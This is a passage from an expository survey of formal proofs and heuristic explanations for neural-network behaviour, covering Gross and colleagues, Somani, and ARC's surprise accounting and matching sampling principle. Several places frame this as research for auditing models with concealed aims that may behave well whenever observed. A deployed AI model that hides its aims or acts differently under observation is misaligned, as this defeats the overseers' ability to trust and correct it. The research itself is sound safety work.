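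Across all the proofs, though, those that use more of the mechanism have lower bounds, because they rely on shorter descriptions, which leave out more detail. Proofs are therefore a fair way to compare explanations only when the proofs are of similar length. Gross and colleagues also say that the proofs taught them nothing fundamentally new about the model, whose mechanism they had already worked out by ordinary methods.

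The later paper *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence that proofs can be used to grade explanations. It studied networks that combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Five objects can be reordered in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had published conflicting explanations of such networks. Wu and colleagues found that groups of neurons represent each reordering by how it rearranges a fixed set of points, such as five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space.

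To test this, they built an idealised network from the explanation, in which the right answer leads by the same margin on every input, so a single calculation covers them all. They then bounded how far the real network could differ from the idealised one, and counted an input as proven only if that difference was too small to overturn the lead. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, and ran three times faster than brute force. They could not get any useful bound from the earlier explanations alone. The speedup is modest, and there was no guarantee that strong for the other 55% of networks, but the proofs did show which explanation captured more of the mechanism.

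### Neurons and learned features

The transformers that Gross and colleagues studied had no neurons, which are harder to summarise because each applies a function whose slope changes abruptly at zero. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analyses a layer of 512 neurons in a network that adds numbers modulo 59, so that 50 + 20 is 11. Earlier researchers had described the layer's inputs and outputs, but they had checked how it turns one into the other only by running the network on every input.

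Yip and colleagues found that the neurons together estimate the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, whose height is the curve's height at one point. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so within 0.05 of that point the rectangle's height is off by at most 0.1. Adding up these maximum errors over all the rectangles bounds the error of the whole layer. The computation needed for this bound grows with the number of weights plus the number of inputs, while brute force grows with the two multiplied together. However, they counted a bound as useful if it only showed that the error was smaller than the quantity estimated, and the result concerns this layer's output, not the accuracy of the whole network.

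In all these cases, people had to write a proof by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines how to automate this with a crosscoder. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs the activations of several layers from one set of features. The proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature affected it, and counts the influence of the other features as error.

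In a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total input to a neuron on average. A training penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with a 20% increase. The bounds were informative within a single block of neurons but still vacuous for the full model. The method removes much of the manual work, but errors still build up between layers.

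### Whether proofs can work for large networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, thinks that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must account for every way in which the parts of a network might interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour in question. In an image classifier, for example, a neuron that detects curves might feed a later neuron that also detects curves. A proof of how the later neuron behaves would have to rule out another neuron that cancels the first one's effect. Researchers who study circuits normally assume that no such neuron exists.

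The underlying difficulty is proving an absence of structure. The digits of π look random, and everyone expects a tenth of them to be zeros in the long run, but nobody has proved it. The Collatz conjecture, also unproven, states that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, you always reach 1. Starting from 6, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. A cryptographic hash function scrambles a file into a short string that looks random, but proving that certain of these functions behave as expected seems out of reach. ARC also mentions the spread of a gas through a room, for which a formal proof is similarly difficult. In each case there is a convincing informal argument that nothing is producing a pattern.

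Because a network is finite, calculation can in principle always settle whether its errors line up. Multiplying out the four matrices showed that the errors in the attention scores did not line up. But a large network needs a proof much shorter than the full calculation, and there may be no brief reason why its errors cancel.

Gross and colleagues accept much of this. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable description of why errors don't compound, and they suggest that typical-case estimates might replace worst-case bounds. ARC reports that such an estimate for the same transformer came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. But Gross and colleagues maintain that the challenges in writing proofs are really challenges in understanding networks. On that view, a loose bound usually means someone has missed some structure.

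The networks that combine reorderings support this view, because a better explanation produced a useful bound after earlier ones had failed to. The attention scores support ARC's view, because the matrices left after removing the main patterns look like noise. Each view may be right about different parts of a network. For whole language models, the evidence currently favours ARC, since even the story-writing model has no useful bound.

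### Restricted inputs and networks built for proof

Another response is to prove less, or to change the network. Somani (2026) does both in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*. Somani aimed to prove that a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small closes quotations with the right mark, single or double, on a declared list of prompts.

Searching the trained model for an exact circuit did not work. A 17-edge circuit for quotation marks failed on one of 512 new prompts. On a similar task with square and curly brackets, circuits that were perfect on the prompts used to find them got 247 of 256 new prompts right in one round and 255 of 256 in the next. The only bracket circuit that was perfect on new prompts kept all 144 attention heads.

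Somani therefore altered the model to avoid several operations that are hard to handle exactly, and replaced the learned rule that determines where certain heads attend with a short program. The final circuit has three connections and one such head. Software verified in 67 seconds that the circuit selects the right mark on all 1,280 listed prompts and that each connection is necessary for some of them.

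Somani acknowledges that running the model is enough to check its answers to the 1,280 prompts. The proof adds a guarantee about infinitely many small changes to the circuit's final activations. If the correct mark's score leads by m, and the weights that produce the two marks' scores differ by a total of w, changing every activation by less than m/w cannot reverse the decision. For example, if m is 3 and w is 150, this limit is 0.02. The smallest limit among the 1,280 prompts was 0.015.

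Trying to prove a claim can also expose a mistake that ordinary testing missed. In a separate experiment, a proposed program for tracking quotation marks agreed with a circuit on every example in a dataset, but the software found a three-symbol input on which they disagreed.

Somani's main proof does not explain the original model. In that model, disabling both heads that the programs later replaced left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct, so the model can also get the answer in a way that the verified circuit omits. The proof also doesn't cover prompts outside the list, and Somani reports an artificial input on which the circuit fails.

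*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead certifies a mechanism for everything within a small distance of one input. Its bounds loosen as the number of dimensions grows, with a gap of 30.2 percentage points at layer 1 of GPT-2. Its multi-layer certificates cover at most four layers of an artificial transformer.

Proofs with these restrictions are useful for a component with a narrow job and a known range of inputs, but less useful for predicting how a general-purpose model will treat text that nobody has thought of. Proofs also need an exact definition of correct behaviour. That is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers or predicting a closing quotation mark, but an auditor looking for concealed aims would first have to define a concealed aim precisely enough to check by calculation.

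## Defeasible arguments that can be overturned later

Most everyday reasoning is *defeasible*, meaning that it is reasonable to accept given what we know now but open to revision when we learn more. For example, if you see the lights on in a café, you can sensibly conclude that it is open, although you might be wrong. A valid proof, by contrast, stays valid whatever anyone discovers later.

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat an inference like this. A *rebutting* defeater supports the opposite conclusion, as a "closed" sign on the café's door would. An *undercutting* defeater only removes support for the original conclusion. If you learn that the café's lights are on a timer, you lose your reason for thinking it is open without gaining one for thinking it is closed.

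ARC doubts that proofs can ever work for large networks, and wants explanations of networks to be defeasible too. Its *heuristic explanations* give a best estimate based on the assumption that things are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection between them. Anyone who finds a missed connection can then revise the estimate.

### The presumption of independence

The default assumption has a simple form for probabilities. If you have estimates for the chances of A and B but know nothing about how they are related, you multiply them:

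P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) illustrates this with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near 10,000, about 1 whole number in 9 is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true for about 1 number in 85. The same reasoning applied to all whole numbers predicts that there are infinitely many twin primes, but nobody has proved this.

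Whether x is prime and whether x + 2 is prime are related. Any prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other connections lower the estimate, but all the known ones together raise it by about 30%. In Pollock's terms, each connection undercuts the assumption of independence, but the revised estimate still supports the conclusion that there are infinitely many twin primes.

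The assumption also predicts, with a probability of 1, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. But one number in each pair is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probability of 1 was wrong because these probabilities allow only for chance, not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection.

Fermat's last theorem provides a longer example. It says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians have proved it, so the heuristic estimates can be compared with the truth. For n = 4, the estimate changes as someone points out one fact after another:

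| Fact pointed out | Estimated chance that a solution exists |
|---|---|
| How common fourth powers and sums of two fourth powers are | 2.8% |
| No solution has 6 as the larger of a and b | 2.3% |
| Multiplying a solution by a whole number gives another, so solutions for different values of a are related | 1.4% |
| Fourth powers and sums of two fourth powers both cluster at the low end of the range | 1.7% |
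| Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

Checking a modest number of other small cases lowers the chance to about 0.01%. The estimate rises and falls along the way, but no single fact changes it much.

For n = 3, by contrast, the basic estimate implies that a solution almost certainly exists, although solutions should be rare. A search of all values up to a million finds none, an outcome with a probability of only about 5% if the estimate is right. The explanation is an algebraic connection that is much harder to notice. Every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0.

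Revisions this large seem rare. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. The heuristic estimate is that there are infinitely many, widely spaced, and in 1988 Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong. Christiano and his co-authors also sampled from a list of 105 pages about unsolved problems in number theory, and estimate that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because they judged their own arguments without a formal standard.

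### The hidden assumption in circuit analysis

As ARC points out, researchers who study circuits already rely on defeasible arguments, usually without stating what they assume. When they infer from the weights between the two curve detectors that the earlier neuron helps activate the later one, they assume that no unseen neuron cancels the effect. Finding such a neuron would undercut the explanation, because the description of the weights would still be correct but would no longer support the conclusion.

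Networks contain unexpected connections, such as those behind the backup heads in GPT-2 small. If someone disabled the usual heads and assumed that all the others would carry on as before, they would overestimate the damage.

### Heuristic estimators

For proofs, there are programs that check whether an argument is valid. Christiano and colleagues would like a similar program for heuristic arguments, which they call a *heuristic estimator*. It takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments, π₁ to πₙ, and returns a best estimate of Y:

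G(Y | π₁, …, πₙ)

For example, Y could be a network's accuracy or the chance that the network produces a certain kind of output. A heuristic estimator always returns a number, even when it has no arguments, whereas a proof checker can't settle a statement until someone supplies a valid proof or disproof. The estimator has to accept several arguments at once because one may raise the estimate and another lower it.

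In the scheme of questions, explanations and errors used for the other forms, the class E contains sets of arguments, and D is the gap between the estimate and the true value. The estimate can be too high or too low, whereas a proved lower bound cannot be too high.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) shows how an estimator should respond to simple arguments. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, the estimator treats each of the 20 digits as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so each digit averages 4.5 and the estimate of Y is 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the next digit is 4 brings it back to 90. Once all 20 digits are known, the estimate equals the exact value, 78.

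Most arguments are harder to combine than these. The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have:

- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- It never contradicts a proof that it has received.
- Irrelevant arguments do not change its estimates.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- It treats quantities as independent when no argument connects them.

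It is easy to propose an estimator that fails, such as the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that anyone has shown to be possible. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, with no apparent pattern. The product AB is then also 0 or 1, so the midpoint is 1/2, although 1/4 would be a sensible estimate. The midpoint is also 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B), so the four estimates add up to 2, although the four products always add up to 1. When the paper appeared, its authors knew of no estimator with all six properties.

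Christiano and his co-authors want arguments that deduce an estimate from a program's structure, as a proof does, but without a proof's certainty. Running a network on random inputs also gives estimates, but it doesn't show why they hold. If a program returns TRUE on 1,000 random inputs, that is strong evidence that it nearly always does, and more convincing than a heuristic argument. But the test would give the same result if someone had scrambled the program's code to hide how it works. Christiano and his co-authors admit that they cannot precisely define the distinction between sampling and the arguments they want.

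### Propagating means and covariances

The 2022 paper also describes simple estimators for calculations made up of additions and multiplications. Suppose we want to estimate the average value of (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

*Mean propagation* tracks only the average of each quantity:

mean of z₁ + z₂ = 0 + 0 = 0

mean of 1 + z₂ = 1 + 0 = 1

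mean of the product ≈ 0 × 1 = 0

The averages of the two sums are exact. The last line assumes that the two sums are independent, which is wrong because both contain z₂ and so tend to be large at the same time.

*Covariance propagation* takes this into account. The covariance of two quantities measures how far they vary together, and is the average of the product of their distances from their means. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so

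Cov(z₁ + z₂, 1 + z₂) = Cov(z₁, z₂) + Cov(z₂, z₂) = 0 + 1 = 1

mean of the product = 0 × 1 + 1 = 1

This is the correct answer.

To continue through a longer calculation, the method also needs the covariance between this product and other quantities. That depends on how three quantities vary together, which it doesn't track. It therefore assumes that they jointly follow a bell curve, which gives

Cov(AB, C) ≈ mean(A) × Cov(B, C) + mean(B) × Cov(A, C)

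For example, if A is z₁ + z₂, B is 1 + z₂ and C is z₂, the covariance is 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1. The method now accounts for connections between pairs, but it still relies on a presumption of independence, which is that there are no further connections among three or more quantities.

A calculation with a million steps has about half a trillion pairs of steps, so tracking them all takes a lot of compute. An argument can instead list the pairs that matter, and the estimator treats the covariance of every other pair as zero. Anyone who thinks the list omits an important pair can add it.

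But treating missing covariances as zero can produce impossible results. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance of X and Y is 0.9, and so is that of Y and Z. Nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2 × Cov(X, Z)

Setting the missing covariance to zero gives an average of −1.2 for a square, which is impossible because squares are never negative. A better guess is that X and Z are related through Y, with a covariance of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the average 0.42. Christiano and colleagues can correct covariances this way, but not connections among larger groups of quantities, at least not without an enormous increase in computation. The method can therefore contradict a simple proof, which means it lacks one of the six properties.

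### Surprise accounting

An estimate may be close to the truth without explaining much, so ARC also needs a way to score the explanation behind it. Its proposal, *surprise accounting*, measures how surprising a behaviour still is once the explanation is known, and adds the surprise in the explanation itself:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Surprise is measured in bits. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit and ten heads in a row have 10. The surprise of the explanation counts the times it "worked out" for no apparent reason, that is, its free choices. The two parts correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but they can be added because both are measured in bits.

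ARC works through an example with a small circuit of logic gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit's top and bottom halves receive the same eight inputs. In each half, seven AND or OR gates combine the inputs in pairs until one value is left, with NOT gates at various points. A final gate combines the two results.

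The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for every input anyone tries. There are four stages to explaining why.

Eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, have 2⁸ = 256 combinations. With no explanation, we treat the output for each combination as a coin toss, so 256 TRUEs have a surprise of 256 bits. The empty explanation itself has a surprise of 0, so the total is 256 bits.

*The final gate.* The last gate is an OR gate. It might have been an AND gate, so noticing this costs 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so each TRUE now has a probability of 0.75. The total is

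1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits

This explanation is not a proof, since an OR gate can output FALSE, but it makes the behaviour much less surprising.

Each gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the leftmost layer, exactly one input in each pair has a NOT gate, so the two values are always opposite and their correlation is −1. In every later layer, either both inputs have a NOT gate or neither does.

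The correlation halves at each layer because nobody has yet noticed a pattern in the AND and OR gates. If two matching gates are of different types, their outputs remain as strongly opposed as their inputs were. If they are of the same type, the correlation disappears. With each case equally likely, the correlation goes from −1 to −0.5, then −0.25, then −0.125 at the final gate. That gate outputs FALSE only when both its inputs are FALSE, which now happens slightly less often. The probability of TRUE rises to

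0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125

There are 15 pairs of matching inputs, and each could have been the same or different, so the pattern costs 15 bits. With the bit for the final gate, the total is

16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits

Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so specifying them takes 7 more bits. By a standard rule of logic, "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)". The bottom half therefore always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of the two is always TRUE. Nothing about the behaviour is surprising any more, so the total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

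| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third row shows a difficulty with searching for explanations by small improvements. Noticing the NOT gates takes 15 bits and saves only slightly more than that, so a search could easily miss the pattern, even though the last step depends on it.

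ARC knows no better explanation is likely, because its researchers built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and making the bottom half its opposite. In general, ARC suggests comparing an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. The best explanation of this circuit is also a proof, but for a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash function, the best one might treat the output as random.

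The same score applies to a lookup table offered as an explanation of a network that has memorised facts. Suppose a network correctly answers 256 yes-or-no questions whose answers follow no pattern. A table of the answers takes 256 bits and leaves no surprise, so its total is the same as that of no explanation. ARC considers the table good enough if no other explanation has a lower total. But if the network relies on a rule, such as "yes for even numbers", an explanation that includes the rule is much shorter, and the table is a poor explanation.

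Counting bits is easy here because every choice has two options. For the weights of a real network, someone first has to decide what counts as unsurprising, and the score depends on that decision.

### Estimates compared with proved bounds

While visiting ARC, Gabriel Wu wrote the explanation on which the heuristic estimates are based. These estimates came closer than the proofs to the number-finding transformer's true accuracy. The explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them.

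Approximating errors instead of bounding them can make a large difference. Suppose a result has 100 errors, each equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. A proof that uses only their size has to allow for all of them having the same sign, for a total of 10. A defeasible argument can assume they are independent and estimate a total of about 1, because most of them typically cancel. If someone then discovers a reason why they all have the same sign, the estimate has to rise to 10, while the proof's bound is unaffected.

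The result for this transformer is encouraging, but it is an easy test because the true accuracy was already known and the researchers who wrote the proof had already worked out the mechanism.

Estimates are less trustworthy for rare events. Christiano and colleagues imagine 15 balls on a frictionless pool table with a line down the middle. The balls all start in the left half and move in random directions. If we treat the balls as independent, each soon has an almost exactly even chance of being in either half, and the remaining bias towards the left shrinks exponentially with time.

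This overlooks the possibility that all the balls start out moving almost parallel to the line, each in its own lane, so that they never collide and stay in the left half for a long time. The chance of this is tiny, but it falls in proportion to 1/t¹⁵, where t is the time. That is slower than exponential decay, so this case eventually accounts for most of the bias. Leaving it out makes an estimate of the bias badly wrong, though it hardly affects the estimated probability that most balls are on the left, which is still close to 50%.

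The same could happen with a network that fails once in a billion uses, where one overlooked connection could cause most of the failures. Sampling is least useful for failures this rare, so a heuristic estimate would be most valuable for them.

### Choosing arguments to mislead

A proof supports its conclusion no matter who wrote it or why, but a heuristic argument can be valid and still make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, with no apparent pattern, so the estimate of their sum is 0. If someone then proves that A is 1, the estimate rises to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the new estimate is further from it than the old one.

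Incomplete evidence can mislead by chance or because someone selected it deliberately. If a sum has 50 terms equal to 1 and 50 equal to −1, a person who reveals only the positive terms can raise the estimate to 50 when the true total is 0. Similarly, a researcher who reports only the attention heads that favour the right answer will make a network look more reliable than it is, even if every report is accurate.

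Having two people with opposite aims take turns presenting arguments, an approach Christiano and colleagues consider, does not solve the problem. Suppose a sum has 100 terms equal to 2 and 200 equal to −1, so the total is 0. The estimator is given these proportions, so its estimate for an unknown term is 0. One person reveals a 2 on each turn and the other a −1. After 100 turns each, the estimate of the total is 200 − 100 = 100. The person arguing for a high total has an advantage only because the terms that help are larger. For some infinite sums, the estimate in such a debate grows without limit although the true value is finite. Proving upper and lower limits on the answer doesn't always help, because in some cases selected arguments can push the estimate back and forth between the limits forever.

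A heuristic estimator cannot prevent this kind of selection, because it receives only the arguments and not the reasons for choosing them. Someone who knows how the arguments were chosen can adjust for the selection. For example, if a person looked for the strongest argument for a high value and found only a weak one, that is evidence that the value is low. But this adjustment requires a judgement about the person, which the formal definition does not include.

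The 2022 paper defends the approach by arguing that the estimate is still a reasonable belief if nobody has selected the arguments to mislead, and that the worst examples involve unusual quantities, such as infinite sums whose positive and negative parts are each infinite. It expresses the hope that for most quantities a good argument will settle the estimate, so that no further argument moves it much. It also says that the whole project would be in question if the problem turned out to affect ordinary quantities too.

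### Errors that an estimator cannot predict

The 2024 paper looks for a stricter test of a good estimator, based on the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if you know that your estimates of a certain kind are usually too low, you should already have raised them.

One version of the principle is called *iterated estimation*. If Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a smaller set taken from it, then

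G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′)

In the square-root example, the estimate is 90.5 after the first digit is known. The estimator's prediction of its estimate after the second digit should also be 90.5. If it predicted a higher estimate, it should raise the current one now. A related property, *error orthogonality*, requires that the error also not be predictable from the estimator's estimates of other quantities.

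These properties are difficult to use. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule that recognises expressions of this form and returns the required answer, without improving any other estimate. The properties also concern the estimator's estimates of its own output, so they give little guidance on how it should handle a simple sum or product.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a criterion that anyone can check from outside, called *accuracy*. It considers many similar expressions and asks whether the errors average out. For an estimator f and some easily computed quantity X, the condition is

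average of (Y − f(Y)) × X = 0

For example, let Y be 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator f(Y) = 3c₂ ignores the first term, so its error is 2c₁. If X is always 1, the condition only requires the error to average zero, and the estimator passes. If X is c₁, the error times c₁ must average zero, but it averages 2, so the estimator fails. Adding a suitable multiple of c₁, the X that revealed the failure, improves the estimator.

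The researchers rejected accuracy after trying it on two harder problems. One was to estimate the average product of several related quantities that jointly follow a bell curve. They proved that finding an accurate estimator of the simplest type, a linear one, is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to certain difficult puzzles, which nobody knows how to do quickly. They suspect the same is true of any accurate estimator. Approximate accuracy is easier in some cases, but they could not settle whether it is feasible in general.

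The other problem was to estimate the permanent of a square table of numbers. To compute a permanent, you find every way to choose one number from each row so that no two share a column, multiply the numbers in each choice, and add up the products. For a table whose first row is 1, 2 and second row is 3, 4, the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. If every number in the table is positive, the permanent is positive too.

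The researchers used linear regression, the standard way to fit a weighted sum to data, to build an accurate estimator from three simple predictors. But it sometimes gave negative estimates for tables of positive numbers. Another natural estimator based on the same predictors avoided this mistake but was inaccurate. The criterion therefore favoured the estimator that made an obvious error. Errors can average out over many tables even when some individual estimates are absurd, and someone who wants to explain one network cares about the estimate for that network.

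The paper concludes that this approach is unlikely to succeed and leaves open how to make the principle precise. There are convincing examples of heuristic arguments, but no general rule for separating good ones from bad ones.

### Facts that a network learned from data

People who search for heuristic explanations assume that patterns have reasons. In 1853 the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that slightly more primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 than leave a remainder of 1. Up to 100, 13 primes leave a remainder of 3 and 11 leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians found a heuristic argument for the difference, but probably not until many decades later. Christiano and colleagues believe that most well-studied patterns in mathematics now have an adequate heuristic explanation, even when they have no proof.

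Neural networks also contain patterns that come from the world. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the name appeared in its training data, and nothing in the network can explain why the former president has that name. An explanation has to accept some such facts, called *empirical regularities*, without deriving them from anything else.

A former ARC researcher thinks the project is most likely to fail here. If an explanation can assume any regularity without explaining it, it can also assume that a model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to. That would be useless to an auditor, because a model with a concealed aim might show the same regularity. Someone has to decide which regularities need an explanation, and the researcher knew of no good way to do so.

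An explanation can also go beyond what the model has learned. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity accounts for both. A program that searches for the best explanation might then derive Newton's theory, which plays no part in the model's behaviour, and run out of computing power before it finds anything related to deception.

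ARC researchers have conceded that every realistic application to safety faces the problem, since any model worth worrying about has learned from real data. They also used to think that an explanation might have to take some logical facts for granted, such as the value of a queen in chess. They now aim to explain everything that happens in a purely computational setting. If a model wins less often after losing its queen, that should follow from the rules of the game and the two players' programs.

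On this newer view, an explanation can leave only facts about the source of the inputs unexplained, preferably simple ones such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". The fact that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so an explanation would have to derive it from the model's workings and from simpler facts about the data.

This is a better answer to where to draw the line than ARC's earlier position, but an explanation has to do much more to satisfy it, as ARC's researchers acknowledge. They also accept that separating what a model learned about its data from how it computes will take further work. They plan to attempt this after they can explain networks in purely computational settings, so the part the critic considers hardest would come near the end. The critic had also argued that a preference for simplicity might not be enough, because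 a concealed aim may not affect a model's performance in training, so an explanation of that performance could omit it.

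## Explanations read by an algorithm instead of a person

*Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes writing explanations of neural networks in a formal language. A person can follow the heuristic argument about Fermat's last theorem, but ARC doesn't expect anyone to follow a complete explanation of a large network, which may be as large as the network and just as unreadable. An algorithm would read the explanation and calculate answers from it, such as how often the network will do something catastrophic. ARC contrasts this with most interpretability research, which aims to give people a partial understanding.

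In terms of the earlier scheme, the class E contains all strings up to roughly the length of the network's weights. Each question in μ is about the average of some output over many inputs, and D is the squared error of the answer. As with proofs, computing time must also count, because brute force always gives an exact answer.

ARC illustrates the possible gain with a program that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless. Suppose it labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. Someone who waits for a catastrophe to turn up in random tests will need about 10¹⁸ runs. But if an explanation shows that the three conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

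10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

and estimating the three factors separately takes only about 3 million runs. The saving depends entirely on the independence. If the conditions always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A person could understand a structure this simple, but ARC expects real networks to contain far more complicated ones.

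### Deducing an estimate from structure

ARC now calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it is deduced from a network's structure without relying on the assumption behind sampling that untried inputs resemble the tried ones.

Suppose a network takes n bits as input and outputs a number. A simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output, and nothing else is known about the network. An estimator then runs the network on a hundred inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the hundred outputs it has checked and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. If n is 20, its estimate is about 0.0001.

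ARC's researchers don't deny that a hundred 1s in a row are strong evidence that the network usually returns 1. Even so, under their rule the estimator may not answer 1 until it has an explanation. If the network does always return 1, they believe that a short explanation of why it does so exists. The rule is meant for models with concealed aims, which may behave well whenever they are observed.

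The rule allows random choices. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of estimating how many numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Each such number scores 1, and every other number scores −1. Sampling adds up the scores of m numbers picked at random and divides the sum by m to estimate the average score. A mechanistic estimator can use the same sum but divides it by 2³⁰, because it treats the unchecked numbers as averaging 0.

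The same researcher applies the rule to a network's parts. If two neurons are correlated on a hundred samples, a mechanistic estimator is not allowed to assume that they are correlated in general. But ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its researchers say they can usually recognise a mechanistic method. This is enough to guide their work, but not to prove or refute general claims about such methods.

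### The matching sampling principle

ARC's main conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that a mechanistic estimator with a suitable explanation can always do at least as well as sampling. Let M be a type of network, M_θ the network with weights θ, and π an explanation of M_θ. The tolerance ε sets how much work the estimator may do, and the estimator is compared with sampling that uses 1/ε² samples.

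In its first form, the conjecture is that every type of network M has an estimator G that works for any weights θ, provided it gets the right π. The explanation can be no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ. For every ε, the estimator must then meet three conditions:

- It takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- Its error satisfies (G(θ, π, ε) − average of M_θ)² ≤ ε² × variance of M_θ.
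- It is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error of an average over 1/ε² random runs. For example, if a network outputs 1 on half its inputs and 0 on the rest, the variance is 0.25. With ε = 0.01, the estimator has to match the expected accuracy of averaging 10,000 runs, so it may be wrong by at most 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

This version is trivial to satisfy, because π can simply state the average output and G can copy it. ARC closes the loophole by splitting the network's input into two parts, a context c and a remainder x. The estimator has to give the average over x for a context drawn at random:

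average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − average over x of M_θ(c, x))² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance of M_θ(c, x)

The explanation cannot depend on the context c. If c has 50 bits, there are about 10¹⁵ contexts, so an explanation the size of an ordinary network is too small to list the answer for each one. It has to describe something about the network that helps with many contexts. ARC asks for accuracy only on average over contexts, because a particular context might contain a complicated program that no explanation written beforehand could cover.

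The case for the conjecture rests on ARC's assumption that patterns have reasons. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a naive estimate is 50%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. If the difference arises because several gates share inputs, an explanation can include that fact. For example, in the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), treating the two halves as independent gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but the true figure is 1/8 because both halves need x₂.

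Alternatively, only the first 10 bits may matter, and the circuit may happen to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There is no reason for that figure, so the explanation only has to specify which bits matter. The estimator can then check all 1,024 cases, which takes less computation than running 10,000 samples.

This case also shows why ARC's general claim is only about matching sampling. If the estimator has time for 512 runs, it can check half the combinations and count the rest as 50/50. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling, so the advantage is small. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks because they contain more structure.

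### Explanations built during training

The principle concerns only whether a good explanation exists, but an explanation is useless if nobody can find it. ARC's "train and explain" version therefore adds an algorithm that finds it. Let T be the training procedure, which turns a string of random choices s into the weights θ. For every T there should be an explaining algorithm that starts from the same s, takes at most a fixed multiple of T's running time, and produces π. The estimator's error has to match that of sampling only on average over both s and c.

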